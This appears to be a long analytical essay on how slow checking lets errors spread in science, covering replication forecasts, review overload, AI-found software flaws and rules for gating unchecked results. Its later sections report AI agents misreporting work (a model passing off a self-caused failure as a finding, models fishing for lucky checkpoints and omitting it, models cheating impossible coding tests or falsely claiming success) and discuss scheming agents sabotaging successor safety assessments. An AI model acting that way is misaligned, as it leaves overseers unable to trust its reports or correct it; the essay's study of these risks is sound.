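The Center then ran a public three-round competition. Entrants estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. The organisers scored them by the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

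| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Predictions improved sharply after the first round, but median accuracy in the second was still only 63 percent, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The third round used claims about health behaviour instead of more SCORE results, and the models' most confident predictions were often wrong. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected the higher replication rate of earlier rounds. With only 41 claims, chance may also explain part of the decline.

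Predictions like these can help researchers decide what to check. In the second round, 67 percent of the lowest-rated claims failed, compared with 22 percent of the highest-rated. A team that could run only a few replications would have found about three times as many failures by testing the lowest-rated claims as by testing the highest-rated. But about a third of the lowest-rated claims did replicate, so a low rating doesn't show that a particular result is wrong, and the claim's verification latency ends only when someone runs the replication.

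### More papers for the same reviewers

Peer review depends on human attention, and the number of papers is growing quickly. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that researchers posted 230,322 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 26.8 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Listings in mathematics rose by 33.5 percent, and were 11.9 percent higher than the trend in other fields would predict. The number of mathematics authors with ten or more submissions rose by 170 percent, though they were still only one in 200 active authors. The timing fits the spread of capable AI, but the study can't show that AI caused the growth.

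If researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and reviewers spend the same total time on them, each manuscript gets 1/k as much scrutiny. With the recent growth on arXiv, k is 1.268, so each manuscript would get 79 percent of the attention it would have received a year earlier. If k were 10, a paper that used to get ten hours of review would get one.

The assumption of constant reviewing time roughly fits figures that *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites from a large system journals use to manage submissions. Between 2018 and 2024, invitations to review more than doubled, while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43 to 22 percent. If invitations only slightly more than doubled, the number accepted hardly changed.

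But the 1/k argument is too simple in other ways. Editors can divide attention unequally, rejecting weak papers quickly and reserving careful review for results that others are likely to use. New authors can also become reviewers, though this helps less if much of the growth comes from existing authors who write more. Software may let a reviewer examine more in an hour. So the share of scrutiny could fall more slowly than 1/k, or not at all for the papers that matter most.

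### When cheaper research lowers verified output

Achim, an economist at the University of York, shows that review can deteriorate even if the number of researchers and papers stays the same. In Achim's model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal editor sees only a project's scope, meaning how ambitious or elaborate it is. Broader projects take more effort to produce and longer to review.

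The editor offers a menu that pairs each level of scope with a depth of review. Researchers value review because it turns a private claim into established knowledge. In the paper's worked example, a review of depth r confirms a sound idea with probability 1 − e^(−λr), where λ measures how quickly evidence turns up. Reviewing a project of scope x may take up to x·r hours, so a project twice as broad can take twice as long to review to the same depth. Reviewers volunteer more time when an average hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge.

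The editor would like to give the strongest research the deepest review, which works only if weaker researchers don't find it worthwhile to imitate the strong:

value of the better review to a weak researcher ≤ extra cost of the broader project

Suppose the better review is worth 3 units to a weak researcher, and the broader project takes 5 units of extra work. Imitating strong researchers isn't worthwhile until AI reduces the extra work to, say, 1 unit. The editor can then demand an even broader project, which raises the extra work to 3 units but gives reviewers more material to read. Or the editor can review strong work less deeply and weak work more deeply, until the difference is worth no more than 1 unit. Both responses use reviewers' time less productively. Achim proves that keeping the original difference in value would eventually take more reviewer hours than any fixed supply.

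Reviewers then notice that their work achieves less and offer fewer hours, which increases the loss. If the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, this response multiplies the original loss by 2/(2 − ε), where ε is the percentage gain in verified knowledge from 1 percent more reviewing time. If ε is 0.5, a 3 percent loss becomes 4 percent.

The main theorem is that once research is cheap enough, further reductions in its cost never increase reviewing time or verified knowledge, and may reduce both. The theorem doesn't specify this threshold, so the model can't be used to tell whether any field has reached it. A continuing decline requires further conditions. Quality must raise the value of a successful review without changing how scope and depth affect its chance of success. Deeper review must take less extra time for better research, and replacing some depth with scope must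 save more reviewing time for better research than for worse. If these conditions fail, the editor may start treating all researchers alike, at which point the decline stops.

The result assumes that the editor can't see quality directly and that AI makes research cheaper without speeding up review. AI could overturn both assumptions. If the editor could see quality directly, cheaper research would never reduce verified knowledge in the model and might increase it. Achim shows that better checking tools and more informative screening before review both help. Fees that rise with a project's scope can also discourage imitation, but the flat fees that some journals charge don't. The model is therefore best read as describing what happens if AI improves only the production of research.

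It also measures how much knowledge reviewers establish, but not how long they take. Society could gain overall even if verified knowledge declined, because research would cost less. But people who build on unreviewed manuscripts would have more of them to choose from and fewer reviewed alternatives.

### Thousands of software flaws, a few hundred repairs

Kaurov and Oreskes expect that machines will soon be able to audit all published research. Experience in software security suggests that finding errors quickly is not enough. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to search important software for security flaws. By 2 November, it had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2 percent of those they reviewed, according to a public dashboard from Anthropic.

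The dashboard includes a ledger of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report to the maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after the software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, a security company. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. The remaining entries were duplicates or had been withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

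The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a patch after receiving a report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out this difference and notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Still, 629 is only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports may have been too recent for maintainers to act on. At the average pace since April, however, maintainers would need about four years to patch the rest, even if no new reports arrived.

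Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed assessment.

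Stenberg's experience doesn't contradict the 94.2 percent, because that figure covers only findings that security firms reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), valid findings also include duplicates and those the maintainers decide not to fix, so the figure can include real flaws that aren't worth a maintainer's time.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and attaches a reproducible demonstration to each report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Preparing each report takes longer, which limits how many KIberblick can send, so the same shortage of attention appears earlier.

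For software users, the latency ends only when a patch reaches them. Similarly, a paper with an error has to wait for an editor to act. The editors Shivantha and colleagues contacted already took a median of 38 months to decide about suspicious papers. If a machine audit sent them ten times as many complaints, unsorted, that wait could get longer.

### Checks that have to wait for the world

SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. Much of that time went into organising hundreds of people, and AI could shorten this part. But researchers repeating a psychology experiment still have to recruit participants and wait for them to respond.

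Suppose a drug trial takes 36 months, including 24 months in which doctors follow the patients. If AI makes all the other work ten times faster, the trial still takes just over 25 months. More agents can't shorten the follow-up. Researchers could sometimes use an earlier sign of benefit instead, such as a tumour shrinking, if they trust it to predict survival. They can also run more trials at once, which lets them check more results but doesn't make any one trial faster.

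A result can go unchecked for a long time because nobody tries to check it, even when the check itself would be much faster. In 1976, archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago. Nearly 50 years later, the first independent team to repeat the study concluded that people had lived there only 4,200 to 8,200 years ago, as The New York Times reports. The original researchers dispute this. Dating a site doesn't take half a century, so most of the delay came before anyone tried. AI could remove much of this kind of delay by making replications easier to plan and cheaper to analyse, provided someone is willing to pay for them.

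Slow checks are also less of a problem when building on a result is equally slow. If every study that relies on a drug trial is itself a trial, the next result can't arrive much sooner than a replication could. Faster planning and analysis would then speed up both, and the error's reproduction number would stay about the same. The danger is greatest when agents can use computation alone to build on a claim that only an experiment can check, such as a proposed function for Anthropic's newly discovered enzyme system.

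### Where checking gains and where it falls behind

So whether errors spread more easily as research accelerates depends on whether building and checking are limited by the same thing. Nobody has measured how the two speeds have changed in each field, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Type of research | Main limit on building | Main limit on checking | Checking compared with building |
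|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems with an agreed formal statement | Computation | Computation, then a short human reading | Keeps up or gains |
| Software with a precise specification | Computation | Computation, once people agree on the specification | Gains |
| AI training methods scored on benchmarks | Computation | Computation, for errors that the score can expose | Keeps up for those errors, falls behind for others |
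| Data analysis with shared data and code | Computation | Computation for reruns, human attention for interpretation | Gains on calculation errors only |
| Data analysis without shared data | Computation | Human attention, to obtain or rebuild the data | Falls behind |
| Arguments and evidence presented in prose | Increasingly computation | Human attention | Falls behind unless AI reviewers become reliable |
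| Clinical trials that build on earlier trials | The world | The world | Stays roughly level |
| Computer-generated hypotheses about biology or long-term AI behaviour | Computation | The world | Falls furthest behind |

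## Is delay the main problem, or is it errors that no check catches?

Rerunning an analysis, however quickly, will never reveal that its data came from an unrepresentative sample. Someone could therefore accept the account of how errors grow and still think that slow checking is the wrong thing to worry about. On this view, the most important factor is coverage, the share of errors that a check can expose.

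### Why a weak check acts like a slow one

Suppose that researchers examine every result once every τ days, and that each examination has a chance q of exposing an error, however the earlier ones turned out. They always need at least one examination, and with probability 1 − q they are back where they started. The average number they need, n, therefore satisfies n = 1 + (1 − q)n, which gives n = 1/q. If the first examination comes τ days after the result appears, the average latency is

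L = τ/q

(If results appear at random times between examinations, the average is shorter by τ/2.)

An examination every 10 days that exposes one error in five gives an average latency of 50 days, the same as a perfect examination after 50 days. The reproduction number becomes R = s·b·τ/q, so doubling the detection chance q lowers R as much as halving the interval τ between examinations. Such poor coverage is a form of delay, and the thesis already allows for it.

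The weak check is riskier than its average suggests, though, because about 11 percent of errors survive ten examinations. The difference matters most if nobody notices inherited errors until someone catches the original. Suppose every member of the family gains one dependent every 50 days. An error would have 1.7 descendants on average when a perfect check caught it on day 50, and 9.7 when the weak check caught it. If the family grew 12 percent faster, the expected number under the weak check would be infinite, because the families of the few uncaught errors would grow faster than the examinations caught those errors.

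The formula fails if the checker misses the same errors every time. When a checker catches 80 percent of 1,000 errors, 200 remain after the first pass. If its misses are random, 40 remain after a second pass and 8 after a third. But if those 200 are all of a kind it can't detect, they remain however many passes it makes. A second pass would catch 160 more errors in the first case and none in the second, but a pass that catches nothing could also mean that no errors are left. To find out which is true, someone has to plant known errors or use a different kind of checker.

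Errors that one check can't detect remain until another check detects them. Suppose a quick check catches 90 percent of errors after one day, and a yearly audit catches the rest after 365. The average latency is 37.4 days. Making the quick check twice as fast reduces this only to 37.0 days, while raising its coverage to 95 percent reduces it to 19.2. This supports the objection that speeding up an already fast check achieves very little. But the damage in this example still comes from waiting for the audit. Coverage becomes a separate problem from latency only if no later check exists, or if the later check comes after the harm has occurred.

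### Do different checkers miss the same things?

Reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the work's author, which is a reason to be wary of AI systems that review AI work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that reviews its own research may therefore approve it for the same reasons it wrote it that way.

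Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse. This preference makes a model's approval of its own work weaker evidence than an outsider's, but it doesn't prove that the model overlooks its own errors. A model might favour its own style and still notice a wrong number.

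Adding a human reviewer may not restore independence if the reviewer works with the same AI. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomized trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

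Both options were defensible, so these choices were not errors. But the trial shows how misleading agreement can be. If two specialists each followed the same agent 86 percent of the time, they would agree on about 76 percent of choices even if the evidence favoured neither option. Anyone comparing their reports would probably take the agreement as confirmation.

### When a failure leads back to its cause

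Building on a result is itself a test, as it was with cold fusion. Faster building should therefore expose false results sooner.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, agrees that science has often corrected itself this way, but adds that this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in fields such as psychology. Even in physics, correction can be slow. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each explained this result by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they are moving, and many physicists abandoned the aether only after Einstein published special relativity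 in 1905.

Explaining a failure away is sometimes correct, because a failure shows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and looked for an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with Newton's law, but there was no planet and the law itself needed replacing.

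The cause of a failure gets harder to trace as more untested results pile up. Suppose a product relies on ten results, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, and fails if any of them is wrong. After a failure, the chance that a particular result is wrong rises only from 10 to 15 percent. If the product relied on three results, that chance would rise to 37 percent. Fast building therefore produces failures sooner but makes each one less informative, unless someone tests the results separately along the way.

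AI agents have already explained failures away. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, measured the abilities of other models. It limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, instead of correcting the limit. Other researchers could have built on this false result.

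Some errors don't make anything fail. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training technique. Both struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a method look better. One model wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and the other model left them out of its report. If another team adopted such a technique, its model would still work, but the team wouldn't see the promised improvement and might blame its own implementation.

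Building is therefore a good test only for errors that cause prompt and obvious failures, and it works best when people can replace one component at a time.

### Several supports with one assumption

A conclusion often rests on several results, so it can still hold if one of them is wrong. If three independent results support a claim, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 percent. The cumulative knowledge process does not include this protection.

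The protection largely disappears if the supports share an assumption. Suppose all three results rely on the same measuring instrument, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is faulty and all three are wrong. The chance that the claim has no sound support then rises from 0.8 to 5.8 percent. More studies with the same instrument could not bring it below 5 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues apply this to the question of whether an AI system is safe. They imagine ten research papers, each providing evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results make scheming very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading, even if every experiment was done properly.

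Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper has a 90 percent chance of being reassuring if the agent is safe and a 30 percent chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case each paper has a 90 percent chance of being reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The same ten results then reduce the probability of scheming only to about 1 in 21. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that probability, but one good test of the theory could change it a lot.

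Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents may share weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), training data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases. The research itself shares methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to identify, as when two papers use the same technique, but a group of papers can have a common weakness even if no two of them seem related. Assessors could try to avoid the problem by relying on a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that it could help to map how the evidence is connected, as engineers sometimes do when they make safety arguments for other systems.

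So redundancy does answer the thesis in fields where the lines of evidence are different, such as when geologists and biologists establish the same date by unrelated methods. A large number of studies does not by itself show that the evidence is of different kinds. For example, nearly all the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried against sycophancy used one basic approach.

### Results that nobody uses

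Most delay may be harmless because many results are never built on. For 1,018 of the 1,330 retracted trials they examined, Xu and colleagues found no systematic review that used the trial. Retracting those trials faster would have made no difference to systematic reviews, though it might have mattered elsewhere.

Average latency can make a field look worse than it is. Suppose that 90 results that no other work builds on wait 1,000 days for a check, while 10 results that many others build on wait 30 days. The average wait is 903 days. Weighted by the number of results that build on each one, the average is 30 days, which is the figure that matters for the spread of errors.

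The objection is weaker because researchers don't choose at random which results to build on. They prefer large improvements and surprising findings, and errors can produce both. If 10 percent of results are wrong and researchers are twice as likely to build on a wrong result as on a correct one, about 18 percent of the results they build on are wrong. Lucky leaderboard scores can have the same effect.

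It is also hard to predict which results people will use. A result can go unnoticed for years, then become popular when someone finds an application for it. The years of neglect do no harm, but they don't make the result more reliable. Automation may also reduce the number of unused results, because an agent can test an extension of an obscure finding for much less than a human team could. That many results go unused is a good reason to choose carefully what to check, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless for the results people do use.

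### Preventing errors instead of catching them sooner

Better training, simpler methods and more careful work could reduce the number of original errors. Whether this helps more than faster checking depends on the reproduction number, R. The table applies the earlier total of 1/(1 − R) wrong results per original error to a field that would have 100 original errors without these improvements.

| R at present | Wrong results at present | With half as many original errors | With half the latency |
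|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 63 | 111 |
| 2/3 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 | 182 |

Halving the number of original errors does more good than halving the latency if R is below two-thirds, and less if R is above it. If R is above 1, preventing original errors reduces the number of families that start but does not stop the remaining ones from growing.

The comparison changes if the original errors do little harm by themselves and only the inherited ones matter. At an R of 0.2, there are 25 inherited errors. Halving the number of original errors leaves 12.5, and halving the latency leaves 11.1. Halving the latency always prevents more inherited errors, though preventing original errors may still take fewer resources.

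Some prevention takes very little effort. If software had recorded every training run automatically, the models that Owen and Bye tested could not have left their repeated runs out of their reports. Other kinds of prevention have a hidden drawback. Developers often train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, which removes the errors that judges notice, so the errors that remain are mostly those that judges miss.

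Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 80. Further training removes 75 of the errors that reviewers would have caught, but only five of the other 20. The agent now makes 20 errors and reviewers catch five, so 15 get through instead of 20. The work has improved, but much less than the reviewers would think, because the number of errors they find has fallen by 94 percent. If they respond by checking less or building faster, the errors could do more harm than before.

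### Why alignment research may lack safe feedback

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem is especially serious in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AI companies hope to have AI agents do much of this research. Their central claim is that these agents could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence of safety, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

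The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts can reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Reasonable experts may disagree on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't state exactly how. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because reviewers will repeatedly approve the same kinds of wrong answer.

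Researchers who want to make AI more capable can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Alignment researchers would ideally measure whether a powerful model does something harmful when it has the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They rely on substitutes, including honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and examinations of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to make fuzzy judgements about how much these substitutes reveal about the model's behaviour in real use, and how to combine the results into one estimate of the risk.

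Human researchers face the same difficulties, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to find:

- Training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test.
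- Agents with the same weights and training are more likely to make the same errors than a group of people would be.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between papers become harder to follow.
- Some arguments may rely on concepts that no human can understand well enough to evaluate.

The second reason could also make errors easier to catch. If AI mistakes differ from human ones, a team of humans and AIs may catch errors that either would miss alone. The first reason limits this benefit, since training would gradually remove the mistakes that people are good at noticing. The fifth reason is a prediction about future systems, and the paper gives no example.

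The paper cites evidence that models behave worse on harder tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. On similar tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of cases. People could catch these errors because they knew the tasks were impossible. The results don't show how often models make false claims that nobody can recognise.

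Early in the process the paper describes, people set the goals, choose the measures and assess the overall risk, while agents run the experiments. Later, the agents also invent the measures and write the assessments, and people review them much as a funding body reviews work it has paid for. At that stage, a flaw in an agent's measure would spread to all the research that tries to improve scores on it. This is the kind of dependence the thesis describes, but faster scoring wouldn't help, because the scores come from the flawed measure.

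The assessments also depend on one another. People begin with Agent 0, which they have reason to trust, and use it to help establish that the slightly more capable Agent 1 is not scheming. If the evidence is good enough, they deploy Agent 1 to help assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person. Suppose each assessment has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong in a way that matters. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one is wrong would be about 18 percent. A scheming agent that passed by mistake could then sabotage the assessment of its successor, so the next assessment might hide the error instead of exposing it.

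In most fields, an undetected error leads to a disappointment or a failed product, and people revise their views. But an overconfident safety assessment may lead people to deploy a dangerous system, and the resulting harm would be the first thing to reveal the mistake. This is what Bowkis and colleagues mean when they write that alignment lacks safe feedback.

The claim is strongest for future systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can test alignment methods on today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning. Early links in the chain therefore receive feedback. That feedback becomes less useful once a model is capable enough to behave well during tests and differently afterwards, or to produce work that its supervisors can't judge.

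For a system like that, the reproduction number is a poor measure of the danger, because a single decision to deploy could cause most of the damage. Latency still matters, because the check has to come before deployment. If the check misses that deadline, it may make little difference whether it is a day late or a year late.

### The case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) classifies research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that others can test. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the future, they mostly have to think and argue. People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with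 conceptual research.

Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is normal science. Researchers can train a model to misbehave, look for the cause inside it and test whether a change fixes the problem. They have better access to the model than neuroscientists have to the brain, and their experiments run at the speed of a computer. If people can judge biology well enough to make progress, they should be able to judge this work too.

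Carlsmith's initial goal, AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, is also more modest than aligning a superhuman system. Reviewers would need to recognise work of a standard people already achieve, and they could use other AI systems to help. Many industries will want reliable ways to judge AI work, so alignment researchers won't have to solve the whole problem alone. However, Carlsmith warns that those solutions might arrive too late if companies automate AI development before other sciences.

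Agents that can do reliable experimental work could help people evaluate the conceptual kind. Carlsmith proposes several experiments in which the experimenters know the right answer but the people being tested do not:

- Two AI systems debate a question, one arguing for the true answer and one for a false answer, to see whether an uninformed judge can tell which is right.
- Physicists who don't specialise in string theory use AI to try to reproduce recent results in the field that the AI has never seen.
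- Someone adds subtle mistakes to philosophical arguments, then tests whether AI assistance helps readers find them.
- Researchers train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark, to learn how it might behave on problems that they can't.

In the formula, these experiments would raise q, the chance that a check exposes an error, rather than shorten the interval τ. They could also find blind spots that repeated checking would never reveal.

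Carlsmith grants that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement. He also accepts that there might be no second try if a safety case is flawed. He is "cautiously optimistic" that an expert-level AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't evaluate, but he doesn't assume it.

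The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same experiments, including planting errors in a collection of papers to see whether reviewers find them. The two sides still disagree about how far success in such tests would carry over to other settings. If a method helps people find errors in string theory, someone must still judge whether it will work on a model that could be hiding its intentions. Better experiments can make that judgement easier, but none can fully replace it before deployment.

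The automated alignment studies at Anthropic offer some support to each side. An ordinary experiment, testing the jailbreak methods on new benchmarks, caught a serious error, but people had to suspect the problem and decide which new benchmarks would be a fair test. Carlsmith's argument is convincing for individual experiments, where a sceptic can usually design another one, but less so for the overall assessment, where correlated errors do the most damage and people have the least practice.

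### When latency is the crux

One way to tell whether delay is a field's main problem is to imagine that all its existing checks returned results immediately. In the example with the contaminated training text, a search on day 0 would have found the test questions before anyone used the filter, so latency was the entire problem. If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, instant scores would not fix the error. Faster checks also wouldn't help if ten safety papers share a mistaken assumption that nobody has a way to test.

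Delay is the main problem if a practical check can expose the error and checkers who miss it once have a fair chance of catching it next time. Other work must also build on the result before the check happens, and rely on it heavily enough to inherit the error. Finally, the harm must grow over time, so that an earlier check prevents much of it. A faulty dataset that many teams reuse meets all these conditions.

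Other remedies should come first if one of these conditions fails. If all the checkers share a blind spot, the field needs a different kind of check. If R is well below two-thirds and the original errors cause most of the harm, preventing them is likely to achieve more for the same effort. If later work builds on only a few results, checking those results matters more than reducing the average delay. And if the first use of a result could be catastrophic, slowing down helps only if someone uses the extra time to develop a check that works.

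Most fields contain both errors that existing checks would catch and errors that they would miss. Faster checking reduces the harm from the errors it catches, but it can make the others more dangerous. A team that gets a clean result within an hour may build on it with more confidence than a team that is still waiting, even though the check could not have found the error that mattered.

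## Should new work wait until the results it uses have been checked?

An organisation that can't check its results faster can still stop people from building on them too soon. The strictest way is a gate, a rule that nobody may use a result until it has passed a stated check. Looser rules limit how much people may build on unchecked work.

### Fifty results a day and forty checks

Suppose, as in the earlier backlog example, that an organisation produces 50 results a day and can check 40. Five percent of its results contain a mistake. The numbers are illustrative, and they rest on these assumptions:

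- Each result relies on one earlier result. A study takes ten days, and the team starts from the newest result that the rules allow.
- A result that relies on a wrong one is also wrong. The exception is when a check exposes the earlier result before the team finishes, because the team can then switch to a sound one without losing time.
- A check is instant once it begins. It exposes every wrong result, including those that only inherited an error, and never rejects a sound one.
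- Checkers take results in order of arrival unless the rule says otherwise.
- When a result fails its check, nobody traces the work that relied on it.
- Teams keep producing 50 results a day for 100 days, even if some of the results have to wait.

With no gate, every result goes into use at once, and the backlog reaches 1,000 by day 100, as before. For the first 50 days no error spreads, because checkers reach each result before anyone finishes a study that relies on it. After that, the wait for a check is long enough for errors to spread. In the last ten days, 26 percent of new results are wrong, although only 5 percent contain a mistake of their own. On day 100 about 246 wrong results are in use, and 196 of them are wrong only because they rely on another wrong result.

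### What a gate changes

With a gate on every result, the checkers still do 40 checks a day. On average 38 results pass, and no wrong result goes into use. But 1,000 results are still waiting on day 100, and 950 of them are sound. This backlog wouldn't delay teams without the gate, because they could use unchecked results, but with it they have to wait 25 days for the newest result. A line of research in which each study builds on the last would complete ten rounds in 100 days without the gate, but only five with it.

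The gate reduces the number of checks that go to wrong results from 338 of 4,000 to 200, without adding any checks. Without the gate, many of these results are wrong only because they inherited an error.

A visible queue also puts pressure on the checkers to hurry. Suppose they clear all 50 results a day by spending a fifth less time on each, and therefore miss one wrong result in five. The backlog disappears, but about 61 wrong results pass over the 100 days. About as many would pass if the checkers picked 40 results a day at random, checked them properly and let the other ten through unchecked. But people would then know which results nobody had checked, whereas hurried checking gives every result that passes the same approval.

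A gate also fails if it requires the wrong kind of check. Rerunning the code, for example, would not have caught the contaminated training text in the first example.

### Limits on layers and on unchecked work

A two-layer limit is a compromise that lets a team use an unchecked result only if the result beneath it has already passed. At most two layers are then unchecked, the team's own result and the one it relies on. In the example, a line of research completes eight rounds instead of ten, and the number of wrong results in use on day 100 falls from 246 to about 98. The rule doesn't shorten the queue, so the waits keep growing. A team can also easily evade it by combining three steps into one long study and calling it a single layer, and an AI agent that works alone for many hours does this unintentionally.

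Another option is to cap the number of unchecked results. If the cap is 200, the organisation reaches it on day 20. After that, it can add a new result only when it finishes checking an earlier one, so output falls to 40 a day. The wait for a check stays at 200/40 = 5 days, short enough for checkers to catch every mistake before another study builds on it. About ten wrong results are in use at any time. The organisation produces 800 fewer results than it would without the cap.

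The cap also gives idle researchers a reason to help with checking, an advantage the example leaves out. If a check takes a tenth of the work of a study, giving up one result a day frees enough time for ten more checks. The organisation could then check 50 results a day and produce 49. This works only if the researchers who produce results can also check them competently.

### Checking the most useful results first

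Checkers can also prioritize the results they expect later studies to use most. Suppose they check the top 40 new results each day and never check the other ten. If they predict well enough that only 2 percent of later studies rely on a skipped result, 51 wrong results are in circulation on day 100, but hardly any studies build on them.

| Rule | New results usable per day | Unchecked results on day 100 | Wrong results in use on day 100 | Rounds in 100 days |
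|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 1,000 | 246 | 10 |
| Gate on every result | 38 | 1,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Two-layer limit | 50, with restrictions | 1,000 | 98 | 8 |
| Cap of 200 unchecked results | 40 from day 20 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Most useful results first, no gate | 50 | 1,000 | 51 | 10 |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from removing the queue of old results, not from good predictions. Picking 40 results at random each day would also remove the queue, and would leave about 61 wrong results in use. Bad predictions are worse than random choice. If half of all later studies relied on the ten skipped results, about 87 wrong results would be in use, many of them with dependents.

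An organisation could combine this order with a full gate by checking the 40 most promising results on the day they appear and never releasing the rest. Lines of research that start from released results would then complete ten rounds without using any wrong results. But nobody would be allowed to use the other 950 sound results, some of which might have turned out to be important.

The table flatters every rule that depends on checks, because the example's checkers have no blind spots.

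### Random audits and fixed waits

A random deep audit checks one randomly chosen result and the chain of earlier results it relies on. At a depth of five, each audit takes six checks, so one audit a day would use 15 percent of the organisation's capacity.

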